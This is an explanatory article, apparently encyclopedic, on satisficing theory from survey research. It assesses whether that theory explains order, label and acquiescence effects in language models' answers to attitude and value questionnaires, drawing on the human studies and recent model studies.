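# Satisficing theory and language models' answers to attitude and value questionnaires

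## Satisficing theory and how a model is given a questionnaire

Satisficing theory is an account from survey research of why people often give answers that are merely good enough. It holds that respondents who find a question hard, or who don't much care about answering it well, put in less effort, and that their answers then depend on the form of the question, such as which option comes first, whether the question is a statement to agree with, and whether "don't know" is an option. Social scientists developed the theory for human respondents in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers now give the same kinds of questionnaire to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what attitudes and values their answers express. Models' answers also vary with the form of the question, so the theory is an obvious candidate for explaining them.

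Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Which matters more for a good society?", and offers "A. Personal freedom" and "B. Equality". The model answers "A". The researcher then swaps the options, making equality A, and asks again in a fresh conversation. The model answers "A" again, so it has ranked each value above the other. The reason is unclear. The model may have no preference and have chosen by the letter, or it may have a slight preference that a stronger pull toward the first option outweighed. It might also have answered consistently if the researcher had let it write out some reasoning first. A person who gave these two answers would raise much the same suspicions, and survey researchers have a fairly detailed theory of when each suspicion is right for people.

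### Four steps, and ways of cutting them short

The theory starts from what a careful answer involves. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, treated an attitude as a structure in long-term memory, a network of beliefs in the loose sense that includes feelings, images and memories of particular experiences. On their account a respondent who answers an attitude question goes through four steps:

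1. Interpret the question, which includes working out which attitude it is about.
2. Retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory.
3. Combine them into a judgment, giving some more weight than others.
4. Select the option that fits the judgment, perhaps after adjusting the answer to agree with earlier ones or to look respectable.

In *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, Pasek and Krosnick give an easy example, a question about watching political television. The respondent works out that the researcher wants to know how often, recalls watching the news for about an hour each Monday and Wednesday, adds this up to two hours a week, and picks "between 1 and 4 hours per week".

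Tourangeau and Rasinski described retrieval as a kind of sampling that favors whatever comes to mind most easily, so even a respondent who has a stable attitude and carries out every step can give different answers on different occasions. Unstable answers are therefore not by themselves evidence that the respondent has no attitude. Tourangeau and Rasinski also expected people in real interviews, who have little interest or time, to carry out the steps superficially.

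The term "satisficing", meaning settling for an option that is good enough, comes from Herbert Simon's criticism of economic theory. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences, and can calculate which course of action ranks highest. The following year, Simon argued that real organisms fall far short of this, adapting well enough to "satisfice" but not, in general, to "optimize". Someone selling a house who decides on a price and takes the first offer above it is satisficing. A better offer might have come, but finding out would have taken time.

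An early use of the idea in survey research concerned values. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, analyzed answers to the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, in which about 470 people rated how important it was for a child to have each of thirteen qualities, such as honesty, good manners and obedience. Almost 10% of them gave all thirteen the same rating. People with more education varied their ratings more (the correlation was .25), as one would expect if distinguishing between thirteen attractive qualities takes mental work that some people find easier than others. Krosnick and Alwin admitted that the measure was crude. They could not observe effort, so they treated flat ratings as the sign of satisficing, but someone who sincerely finds all thirteen qualities extremely important would give the same ratings.

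Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) turned the idea into a general theory. When the best answer would take substantial effort, some respondents settle for a satisfactory one. Weak satisficers carry out all four steps with less care, retrieving and combining information in an incomplete or biased way, and tend to take the first acceptable option. Strong satisficers skip retrieval and judgment, read the question superficially, and look to its wording for a cue to an answer that would be easy to defend. If they find no cue, they choose arbitrarily. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, placed optimizing (all four steps, done thoroughly) at one end of a continuum and strong satisficing at the other, with degrees of weak satisficing in between.

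*Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts et al., 2019), a systematic review of the field, lists the symptoms Krosnick assigned to each degree of satisficing. Weak satisficing produces primacy and recency effects, where an option is chosen more often because it comes first or last, and acquiescence, which is agreeing with a statement whatever its content. Strong satisficing produces nondifferentiation (the flat ratings above), "don't know" answers from people who could have formed an opinion, endorsement of the status quo, and "mental coin-flipping".

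The made-up model could be always taking the first option or choosing at random between the two. If it always takes the first, it will contradict itself every time the researcher swaps the options, whereas random choice will produce a contradiction half the time. The researcher would need more than one pair of answers to tell which it is doing, but a few hundred pairs would be enough.

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

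Krosnick argued that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. A task is difficult if the question or its options are hard to interpret, if answering requires a lot of searching memory and working with what is retrieved, or if the interviewer reads fast or something distracts the respondent. Ability covers skill at complex mental operations, practice in thinking about the topic, and having a ready-made judgment about it. Motivation depends on how much a person enjoys thinking in general, how important the topic is to them, whether they believe the survey will do any good, how the interviewer behaves, and how tired they have become.

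Krosnick thought that the three probably multiply each other's effects instead of simply adding up. Roberts and colleagues give his formula as

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1\,(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2\,(\text{ability}) \times a_3\,(\text{motivation})}$$

where the $a$'s are weights. This can't be a literal probability, since nothing keeps the ratio below 1, and nobody has natural units for motivation. Its use is in the shape. Set the weights to 1 and double the difficulty from 1 to 2. If ability times motivation equals 1, the ratio rises by 1; if it equals 4, the ratio rises by only a quarter. So a harder question should do most damage among people who are less able or less interested, and a capable, keen respondent should hardly notice. That is a prediction about interactions, and it is a good deal more specific than the prediction that hard questions get worse answers.

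The human evidence for it is mixed. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015. Of the 78 that looked at task difficulty, 58 found a significant effect on the quality of answers; for motivation it was 39 of 57, and for ability 39 of 64. But of the 64 articles that examined more than one of the three, and so could have tested how they combine, only half reported a significant interaction. The record also depends heavily on the symptom:

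| Symptom | Articles | With effects the theory predicts | With effects that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Nondifferentiation | 37 | 15 | 12 |

For option order and "don't know" the theory does reasonably well. For acquiescence and nondifferentiation it does not do much better than break even, and Roberts and colleagues suspect that agreeing with statements often has cultural or personal causes that have nothing to do with effort. Even these figures may flatter the theory, because journals are more willing to publish an effect than the lack of one. (On the other side, many of the articles never set out to test the theory, so a contradictory result in one of them is weaker evidence than it looks.)

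Personal interest in the topic, one ingredient of motivation, has failed more than once to predict more careful answers. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to discriminate more carefully than childless people among the qualities of a child, and found no difference. A later study of option order found effects no weaker among people who cared about the topic or felt certain of their opinion, a result Krosnick called the only surprise in that literature.

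The theory is also ambiguous about whether satisficing has to be a decision, which hardly matters for people but matters a lot for language models. Krosnick's phrasing suggests that respondents get tired and decide to lower their standards and put in less effort. Roberts and colleagues point out that research on judgment describes many mental shortcuts as automatic rather than chosen. A language model is unlikely to satisfice if that requires a respondent who would rather be doing something else, but it is an open question whether models satisfice if all it requires is a process that stops before the work is complete.

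### How a language model takes a questionnaire

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, it computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The researcher chooses the number $T$, called the temperature. At $T=1$, the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model learned; in the limit as $T$ approaches 0, it always takes the most likely token. To get a longer answer, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

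To administer a survey item, a researcher writes a prompt, which is a text that a suitable answer would naturally follow. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) used a typical template, though to classify scientific papers rather than to measure attitudes. The template contains a paper's abstract, a question about the paper's main contribution, three options labeled A, B and C, and a request to respond with only the chosen option. Li set the temperature to 0, limited the output to one token, and recorded the model's probabilities for that token. Each of these choices can affect what the researcher concludes.

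The choice between reading probabilities and reading text, for example, can change what a researcher finds. Suppose that the made-up model favors freedom by 0.3 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities) and favors whichever option comes first by 0.5. With freedom first, the two effects add up to 0.8, and freedom gets 69% of the probability. With equality first, they partly cancel to give −0.2, and freedom gets 45%. At temperature 0, the printed answer is "A" both times, which means freedom in one version and equality in the other, so the answers contradict each other. The probabilities show a mild preference for freedom and a larger order effect. At temperature 1, the researcher could find the same two effects from text alone by asking each version many times and counting the answers.

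Probabilities can also mislead, because researchers usually compare only the letters on offer, dividing the probability of "A" by the total for "A" and "B". If "A" has 3%, "B" has 1%, and the other 96% is on words that would begin a refusal or a discussion of both sides, this calculation gives a 75% preference for A, even though the model would most likely have refused or discussed both sides.

Forced choice, an instruction to name one option and add nothing, is therefore popular because it produces data that are easy to score. It also removes the "don't know" option and any room to reason before answering. A model that must answer in one token has to do whatever interpreting, retrieving, judging and selecting it does in the computation for that token. For a standard model and prompts of equal length, this takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. A model that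 may write before it answers can bring up considerations and weigh them, and its final choice then draws on that text. This looks more like the four steps, though the visible reasoning need not be what determines the answer.

A researcher must also decide whether to put each item in its own conversation or all of them in one. People answer each question after seeing the earlier ones, and this can affect their answers. In an experiment by Tourangeau and Rasinski, 12.5% of people favored the obscure Monetary Control Bill when the preceding questions were neutral, but 27.5% did when the questions just before it were about inflation. Presumably they took the bill for a measure against inflation. If a model receives one item per conversation, nothing carries over from the other items, so there can be no such effect and nothing like fatigue. If it receives all the items in one conversation, its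 previous answers are in its context.

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately used earlier answers to shift later ones. They gave twelve models the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic and a social axis using 62 political statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one condition, the prompt first attributed to the model a set of answers to a moral questionnaire. Changing those answers from rejecting to endorsing the items on care and harm moved the models' average position 5.8 points toward the economic left and 3.7 toward social libertarianism, on axes from −10 to 10. Few questionnaires shift answers this much by accident, but when a battery is given in one conversation, a model's value score still depends partly on the other questions in the battery.

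Researchers must also choose between a base model and an instruction-tuned one. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question, or an answer in the voice of someone who typically fills in such forms. Researchers therefore mostly read its probabilities. An instruction-tuned model has had further training that makes it respond as an assistant. Li used instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, which their developers trained on example responses and then on pairs of better and worse ones. "The model's values" usually means the values that an instruction-tuned model expresses. Comparing that model with its base model is also useful, because a response bias that only one of them shows must have something to do with the further training.

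### What a test of the analogy needs

Li compares language models to human satisficers. In Li's account, people satisfice by shortening the four steps, and models do so by falling back on frequent patterns, or on tokens they are biased toward by default, instead of working through the prompt. Li borrowed three checks from survey practice. *Option randomization* keeps the letters in order and moves the contents, so that "new finding" is sometimes A and sometimes C. *Position randomization* keeps each letter attached to its content and moves the pairs around the list. *Reverse validation* means asking the model which contributions are *not* the paper's main one and checking for contradictions.

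Li applied these checks to 816 biomedical papers that experts had already classified, using Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Between 5% and 25% of the classifications changed, with fewer changes in the larger models. In the rare categories, about half of the classifications that agreed with the experts were unreliable. Li also proposed a score, computed from the model's probabilities, that measures how far its answer in a given case is from random guessing.

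This seems a sound way to catch unreliable answers, and the finding about rare categories is a warning to anyone who checks only accuracy. But it doesn't show that the models were satisficing. A model with a consistent bias toward the letter A would fail option randomization, and so would one that guesses. Larger models were steadier, which fits the theory's claim about ability, but it fits equally well with almost any theory on which larger models do most things better. Classifying papers also differs from answering a values questionnaire, because each paper has an expert label to check the answer against. When a model's answer about freedom and equality changes, it is unclear whether there was a correct answer.

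In survey research, Roberts and colleagues found "little appetite" among researchers for trying to falsify satisficing theory. When the predicted effects did not appear, researchers usually concluded that respondents in that survey had not been satisficing. If they can always conclude this, "satisficing" is only a label for bad answers. To explain language models' answers, the theory has to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

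Direction is one. For lists of separate options, Krosnick's prediction depends on how the options reach the respondent. A reader starts at the top and tends to look for reasons in favor of each option in turn. Most options on a survey are reasonable, so the early ones find support, and by the time the later ones come up the reader is tired or has already stopped. That gives a primacy effect. A listener has barely begun to think about one option when the interviewer reads the next, and when the reading stops the last option is the freshest in memory, so recency should be the more common result. (On rating scales the theory predicts primacy either way.)

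In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) test the theory properly, using predictions that could each have failed. They collected 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each experiment, half the respondents heard two options in one order and half heard them in the other. The theory predicts recency here because respondents were listening rather than reading. About four in five experiments showed no significant effect, but 19.2% showed significant recency and only 1.8% significant primacy. The average shift was small, at 2.2 percentage points. As the theory also predicts, the shift was larger when the question was harder to understand, particularly among the least educated, and when many questions had come before.

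It is less clear what the theory predicts for a model. The prompt is written text, which suggests primacy, but the last option is closest to where the answer goes, which suggests recency. Li also notes that these models process text in order, so the representation of a later option can draw on the earlier ones but not the other way round. A researcher could explain either result as satisficing, so the explanation counts as a prediction only if they choose the expected result before looking at the data.

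The effects should also grow where the three causes are stronger. Order effects should be larger on harder questions and in less capable models, and larger still when less capable models answer harder questions. Motivation, the third cause, would need a defensible stand-in.

Finally, the theory implies that some changes to a question should not affect people's answers. Replacing the labels A and B with C and D, or adding a blank line before the options, makes the question no harder and so gives people no new reason to cut corners. If such changes shift a model's answers as much as reordering the options does, the model's order effects may look like those of a human satisficer, but they probably result from how the model processes the characters in the prompt and have little to do with effort.

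## The order and labels of answer options

Satisficing theory makes its most specific predictions about the order of the options. People who read a list should favor the first options (primacy), and people who hear it should usually favor the last (recency). Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, gave two reasons besides stopping early why readers should favor the first options. Those options set a standard for judging the others, and thoughts about earlier options interfere with considering those at the bottom of a long list. They expected the effect to be largest when the list is long and several options look about equally good.

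When questions are read aloud, the interviewer sets the pace and usually pauses longest after the last option, so respondents think about that option most. Holbrook and colleagues found mostly recency effects in their telephone experiments. They also studied how interviewers read questions aloud, and the interviewers' pauses help to explain why some types of question are especially prone to these effects. Memory also matters if the list is long, because people tend to remember its beginning and end. Respondents who have the options on a printed card don't need to remember them. A model's prompt is like the card in this respect, because it still contains every option when the model answers.

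Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction for readers with a question about values. In the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers handed people a card listing thirteen qualities of a child and asked which three were most desirable. About two-thirds of respondents saw the qualities in the standard order, and the rest saw them in reverse.

| Quality | Place on the standard card | In the top three, standard order | In the top three, reversed order |
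|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Considerate | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

These effects are large. Good manners fell from fifth most popular quality to eleventh when it moved to the bottom of the card. The effects were generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as the theory predicts. When the interviewers then asked for the three *least* important qualities, order made almost no difference, perhaps because people now knew the list and had fewer options left. Order also had much less effect on which values went together than on which looked popular. Some people tend to value obedience and manners while others value judgment and curiosity, and this contrast had the same structure in both groups.

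### Rating scales

Unlike the options in a list like this, the points on a rating scale form a sequence. Someone who hears "strongly agree" can guess the rest of the scale, so being freshest in memory gives the last point little advantage. Neighboring points also differ only in degree, so a respondent whose considered answer would be "somewhat agree" may find "strongly agree" close enough and stop there. The theory therefore predicts that both readers and listeners will tend to favor the start of a rating scale.

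Satisficing doesn't fully explain why people tend to choose points near the start of a rating scale. Keusch and Yang (2018), in *Is satisficing responsible for response order effects in rating scale questions?*, analyzed five experiments on scale direction. They found that this tendency was stronger among people who sped through the survey, but it also appeared among those at low risk of satisficing. Perhaps the first point on the scale sets a standard for everyone, which was one of Krosnick and Alwin's reasons for expecting primacy effects. A scale-direction effect is therefore not enough to show that a person was satisficing, let alone that a model was.

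### Models that prefer "A"

In the first large studies of language models, order effects were much larger than any in the telephone polls. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as sex, employment and health insurance. The researchers labeled the options A, B and so on, read each model's probabilities for those letters, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

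They then moved the answer texts around while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured what they called A-bias:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options and $P(\text{"A"})$ is the average probability of "A" over all the orders. A model that responds only to the content has an A-bias of zero, because each text is labeled "A" equally often. On a two-option question, a model that always answers "A" scores 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and models with at most a few billion parameters almost always gave the same letter. Instruction tuning did not reduce the bias much. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

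Averaging over the orders removes this bias. Base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the size of the model. Without information about a person, 50% is a sensible probability that the person is female. But it is too high for whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, a question to which most people answer no.

Averaging over answer orders can produce an even split in two ways. A model that always answers "A" gives each text all of its probability in the orders where that text is labeled "A" and none in the others, which averages out to exactly even. A model that gives each letter equal probability in every order has the same average. Smaller base models seem to have been closer to always answering "A", while the larger ones already spread their probability fairly evenly before any averaging.

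Instruction-tuned models distinguished more between questions, but their averaged answers were still closer to an even split than to the answers of the US population. Even GPT-4's answers, the most human-like of them, were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. These are factual questions about an unspecified person, so the results can't show that a model lacks attitudes. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same pattern on several thousand questions from opinion and values surveys, including the World Values Survey. They left OpenAI's models out of most of these tests because of cost.

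### Reversed options and misspelled questions

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, worked with opinion questions from the start. They took 271 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with at least three options, and reversed the options. A typical one asks how important having children is for a woman to live a fulfilling life, with options from "essential" to "not important". The letters stayed in place, so "essential" was A in one version and C in the other. They asked each of nine models every question 50 times at temperature 1 and accepted only a letter as the answer. (They also tried letting the models explain their reasoning, and saw little change.)

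Their most useful addition was a set of controls. They introduced typing errors into the questions by replacing letters at random, swapping neighboring letters, or scrambling the letters in the middle of words. Research on reading suggests that people cope well with such errors, so these errors, like new labels or an extra blank line, should matter much less than the order of the options.

| Model | Change when options are reversed | Largest change from typing errors |
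|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | +24.9 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 13B, base | +45.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | +5.1 | +3.2 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | −9.8 | +12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | −9.3 | +10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | −0.5 (not significant) | +15.0 |
| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | −9.7 | +8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 (not significant) | +16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | +11.9 |

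The figures appear to be percentage points. In the base models, reversing the options had a larger effect than any of the typing errors. In five of the six models with further training, at least one kind of typing error had a larger effect than reversing the options, though this comparison slightly favors the typing errors because it uses the largest of their three effects. The result makes it harder to explain these models' order effects as satisficing, but it doesn't rule that explanation out, because a badly misspelled question is harder to interpret, and Krosnick counts difficulty of interpretation among the causes of satisficing. Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the misspelled questions to people, so the claim that human answers would stay the same rests on earlier research.

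The signs in the table are harder to interpret than the sizes. Tjuatja and colleagues treat a positive change as primacy, but under their printed formula it would be recency. The formula takes the number of times the model chose the last option in the reversed version and subtracts the number of times it chose the first option in the original. Both counts are for the same option, so a positive result would mean that the model chose it more often when it came last.

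According to the appendix, the researchers converted the reversed answers back to the original order, which makes the problem worse. If they did that before applying the formula, "the last option" means the text that was originally last, which comes first in the reversed version. The formula would then compare two different texts, both in first place, and a model that always answered "A" would score zero.

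The formula probably contains a mistake and positive scores do mean primacy, at least for the base models, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models favor "A". The paper that gives the formula doesn't settle this. If the scores measure an order effect at all, the base models and the further-trained ones showed opposite effects, so neither primacy nor recency describes all nine models.

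### Recency on the World Values Survey

A later study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025), found an effect in a single direction. The researchers gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and several Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each question had 12 versions, the original and 11 altered ones, and the researchers asked each model every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 forced-choice interviews.

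Rupprecht and colleagues expected primacy but found recency in all nine models. Every model chose the first option more often when it was moved to the end. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with the largest in Llama 3.1 8B. That increase started from a low rate, since an option can become 21 times as popular only if the model originally chose it in fewer than 5% of its 1,550 answers per version. It is still very large by the standards of human surveys.

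Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that the models may resemble people in oral surveys, who tend to favor the last option they hear. But people show that tendency when choosing from lists of separate options. The World Values Survey questions here use rating scales of three to ten points, and all nine models favored the end of the scale. On rating scales, satisficing theory predicts that people will favor the start, even when they hear the options read aloud.

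Two features of the design complicate the result. First, the original list ends with "don't know", so reversing it puts "don't know" at the front. In the original version, 40% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B were "don't know" or unusable, compared with only 8% in the reversed version. This drop also looks like a pull toward the last position, but it means that some of the gain for the old first option may come from answers that had previously gone to "don't know". Second, many questions list the scale in their own wording ("very important, rather important, ..."), which the researchers did not change. In the reversed version, the scale therefore appears in one order in the question and in the opposite order in the options.

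This study also included typing errors, and again they mattered about as much as order for some models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same spread of answers on 69% of questions after the researchers reversed the options, and on 68% after they replaced random letters in the question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 50% and 52%. Larger models were generally steadier. Unlike the typing errors, reversing the options moved every model's answers in a consistent direction, toward the end of the list. A general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt would explain why answers change, but not why they all shifted the same way.

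### Separating position from label

When a model favors option A, it may be favoring the letter or the first position, and most studies can't distinguish the two. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models on what teachers need to know, moved the correct answer through positions A to D and found that some models avoided D. Since D was always last, the models could have been avoiding either the letter or the position. *PageRecall* (2026) reports a system that favored D, choosing it on 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. Asking each question three times with the texts rearranged and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, but 20 answers were still D. This method can reduce a bias without showing whether it is toward the letter or the position.

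The studies of survey questions differ in what they moved:

| Study | What moved | What stayed together | What a change in answers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, main test | Answer texts | Letter and position | Letter and position effects combined |
| Tjuatja and colleagues | Answer texts | Letter and position | Letter and position effects combined |
| Rupprecht and colleagues | Texts with their numbers | Number and text | Position effect, apart from the complications above |
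| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, follow-up | Texts and letters separately | Nothing | Letter and position effects separately |

In Rupprecht and colleagues' examples, reversing the list moves "1 = Very important" to the last line, where it keeps its number. (One sentence in their description implies that the numbers don't move with the answers, but the examples clearly show that they do.) A bias toward the number 1 would therefore favor the same answer in both versions and could not produce the recency effect they found.

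The follow-up by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues has the most informative of these designs. They shuffled the letters as well as the answer texts, so that a question about sex might offer "B. Male" and then "A. Female". They tested several families of base models and collected 3,000 sets of probabilities for each question under different arrangements. Most models showed both letter bias and position bias on most questions. Letter bias was more widespread and persisted in larger models, where position bias weakened.

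The researchers suspected that the models chose "A" more often because it is a common word at the start of English sentences. "I" is even more common there, so they replaced the label "B" with "I". The small models then chose "I" more often than "A". The researchers also tried letters that seldom stand alone as words and have similar frequencies, such as "R", "S" and "N". Letter bias became somewhat less common, but position bias grew substantially. These models seem to follow the label when one label stands out, and to rely more on position when none does.

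Satisficing theory can accommodate a respondent who falls back on position when the content is hard to judge, but it doesn't predict that labeling the second option "I" makes it more likely to be chosen. For small base models at least, much of the apparent primacy effect is a tendency to continue text with common words.

### Results from 2026

Newer work separates two things that a single bias score mixes together. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models, base and further-trained, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. These questions have correct answers, so they are not about attitudes, but the arithmetic carries over. Ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every text appears once at every letter. If the model sticks with the same text throughout, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions on which it switches can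 make some letters more popular than others. It follows that

$$\text{unevenness of letters} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The left side is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option text when the order changes. The positional skew is the same standard deviation calculated only from the answers to those questions.

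Suppose two models both answer "A" 60% of the time on questions with two options. The first changes its choice on half the questions when the options are swapped, and 70% of its answers to those questions are "A". The second changes its choice on only a fifth of the questions, but always answers "A" to those. The unevenness is 0.1 for both (0.5 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.5). Their answers are very different as evidence about attitudes, because the order of the options decides half of the first model's answers and only a fifth of the second's.

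Ok and colleagues found that models flipped mostly on questions where their two leading options were close in probability. When they flipped, they leaned toward the letters they favored in general, which the researchers had estimated from other questions. Near-ties are also where Krosnick and Alwin expected order effects in people, so on this point the models fit the theory. But almost any account would expect close calls to be the easiest to tip. (Tjuatja and colleagues, working with opinion questions, found no link between a model's uncertainty and the size of its response effects in seven of their nine models.)

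Of the two usual remedies, dividing out a model's general preference for each letter reduced the skew but removed almost none of the flips. The other, combining each order with its reverse, removed about a third of the flips, partly by producing the same wrong answer every time. Attitude questions have no answer key that would reveal this.

The order effect has become small in some recent models. As a check, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to side with the user, put each item to a model 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. Changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference. Models chose an option 2.1 percentage points more often when it came first. This is about the same as the average effect in Holbrook's telephone polls, though there the last option gained. In 82.7% of cases a model gave the same answer all 33 times.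 If the 2.1 points are an average over all cases, the effect in the remaining 17.3% must average about 12 points, so a small overall average can hide a fairly large effect on questions where a model's answers vary.

The exception was GPT-5 mini, which in another part of the study showed order effects of up to 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions. Neither GPT-5 mini nor Claude Sonnet 4.6, another model in the study, is among the strongest models of late 2026, and a check on verdicts in a sycophancy study is only indirect evidence about values questionnaires. Still, a small advantage for the first option fits the theory's prediction for a written list, and the study found no letter effect, which rules out the simplest rival explanation in this case.

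*Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, reports a similarly reassuring result. Its main measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584 when the researchers reversed an agree–disagree scale. Position still had a visible effect in the more detailed results. An overall figure can stay almost the same while individual answers shift in opposite directions, so it is weak evidence about whether order affects a particular question.

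### What averaging over orders leaves open

Many researchers now routinely counterbalance the order of options. For example, in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three models 158 opinion questions about gender, each with six different orders of the options. This is clearly better than using one order, but the average over orders is not necessarily the model's preference, even with only two options and unlimited data.

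Suppose that a model chooses option X 90% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 65%. That is the model's preference if coming first adds a fixed number of points $d$ to an underlying preference $p$ and coming second subtracts the same number:

$$p + d = 0.9, \qquad p - d = 0.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.65,\; d = 0.25$$

Now suppose instead that in a share $s$ of its answers the model simply takes whatever comes first, and that in the rest it ignores the order and chooses X with probability $q$. Then

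$$s + (1-s)\,q = 0.9, \qquad (1-s)\,q = 0.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.5,\; q = 0.8$$

On this account, half of the answers ignore the content, and the model chooses X 80% of the time when it considers the content. If the effect of order is constant in log-odds, as in the earlier example about freedom and equality, the preference for X is 71%. All three accounts fit the data perfectly.

Asking more questions won't settle the choice between 65% and 80%, because any pair of numbers that fits the fixed-points account also fits the half-and-half account, with $s = 2d$ and $q = (p-d)/(1-2d)$. The accounts differ in their explanation of what produced the data. The half-and-half account is close to strong satisficing.

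With two options, the three accounts always agree about which one the model prefers, so averaging is safe if that is all the researcher needs to know. It is less safe for measuring how strong the preference is or for comparing models. Suppose two models both prefer X 80% of the time when they consider the content, but one always considers it and the other does so only half the time and otherwise takes the first option. Their averages will be 80% and 65%, and the second will seem to have more moderate values. If a model always takes the first option, its average will be 50% whatever it would have preferred after considering the content. This is one reason to be careful with the even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

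To separate the accounts, a researcher has to change something other than the order, for example by adding an obviously absurd option and putting it first. If the model picks whatever comes first in half of its answers, it should choose the absurd option about half the time. A weak satisficer would pass over it and choose the first acceptable option.

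## Agreement with statements regardless of content

Many attitude questionnaires present a statement, such as "The government should do more to reduce inequality", and ask whether the respondent agrees. The main worry with this format is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. A single answer can't reveal acquiescence, because someone who agrees may hold that view. Researchers therefore compare answers to a statement with answers to its opposite.

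Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser compared answers to statements with answers to their opposites in *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010), a review of research on writing survey questions. On average, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two figures would be about equal if people answered by content alone. When the same people answered both versions, 22% agreed with both, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick and Presser put the average effect at about 10 percentage points.

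### Why people agree

One explanation for agreement regardless of content is that some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike contradicting anyone. Another is that respondents defer to the researcher, assuming that the researcher knows more than they do and believes the statement. Satisficing theory offers a third. People who consider a claim tend to look first for reasons to accept it, and a weak satisficer stops before reaching the reasons against it. A strong satisficer agrees without evaluating the claim at all, assuming that a statement is probably reasonable if someone put it in a survey.

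According to Krosnick's 1999 review, acquiescence is more common among people with less education and people who don't enjoy thinking. It is also more common on difficult questions, late in a long questionnaire, and on the telephone rather than face to face. Politeness doesn't explain the effects of difficulty or fatigue, and neither politeness nor deference explains the telephone result, since both should be stronger with the interviewer in the room. The education result is weaker evidence for satisficing, because less educated people may also feel more deferential. People also acquiesce more when they think the person asking has higher status, which fits the deference explanation. Politeness, deference and satisficing could each be partly right, which may be why the articles on acquiescence that Roberts and colleagues reviewed gave satisficing theory so little clear support.

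The SOM Institute (2023), a Swedish survey organization, cites an eye-tracking study in which people processed questions more intensely when the answer options were written for the particular item than when they were agree–disagree options. This suggests that the agree–disagree format lets people think less, but not that thinking less leads them to agree.

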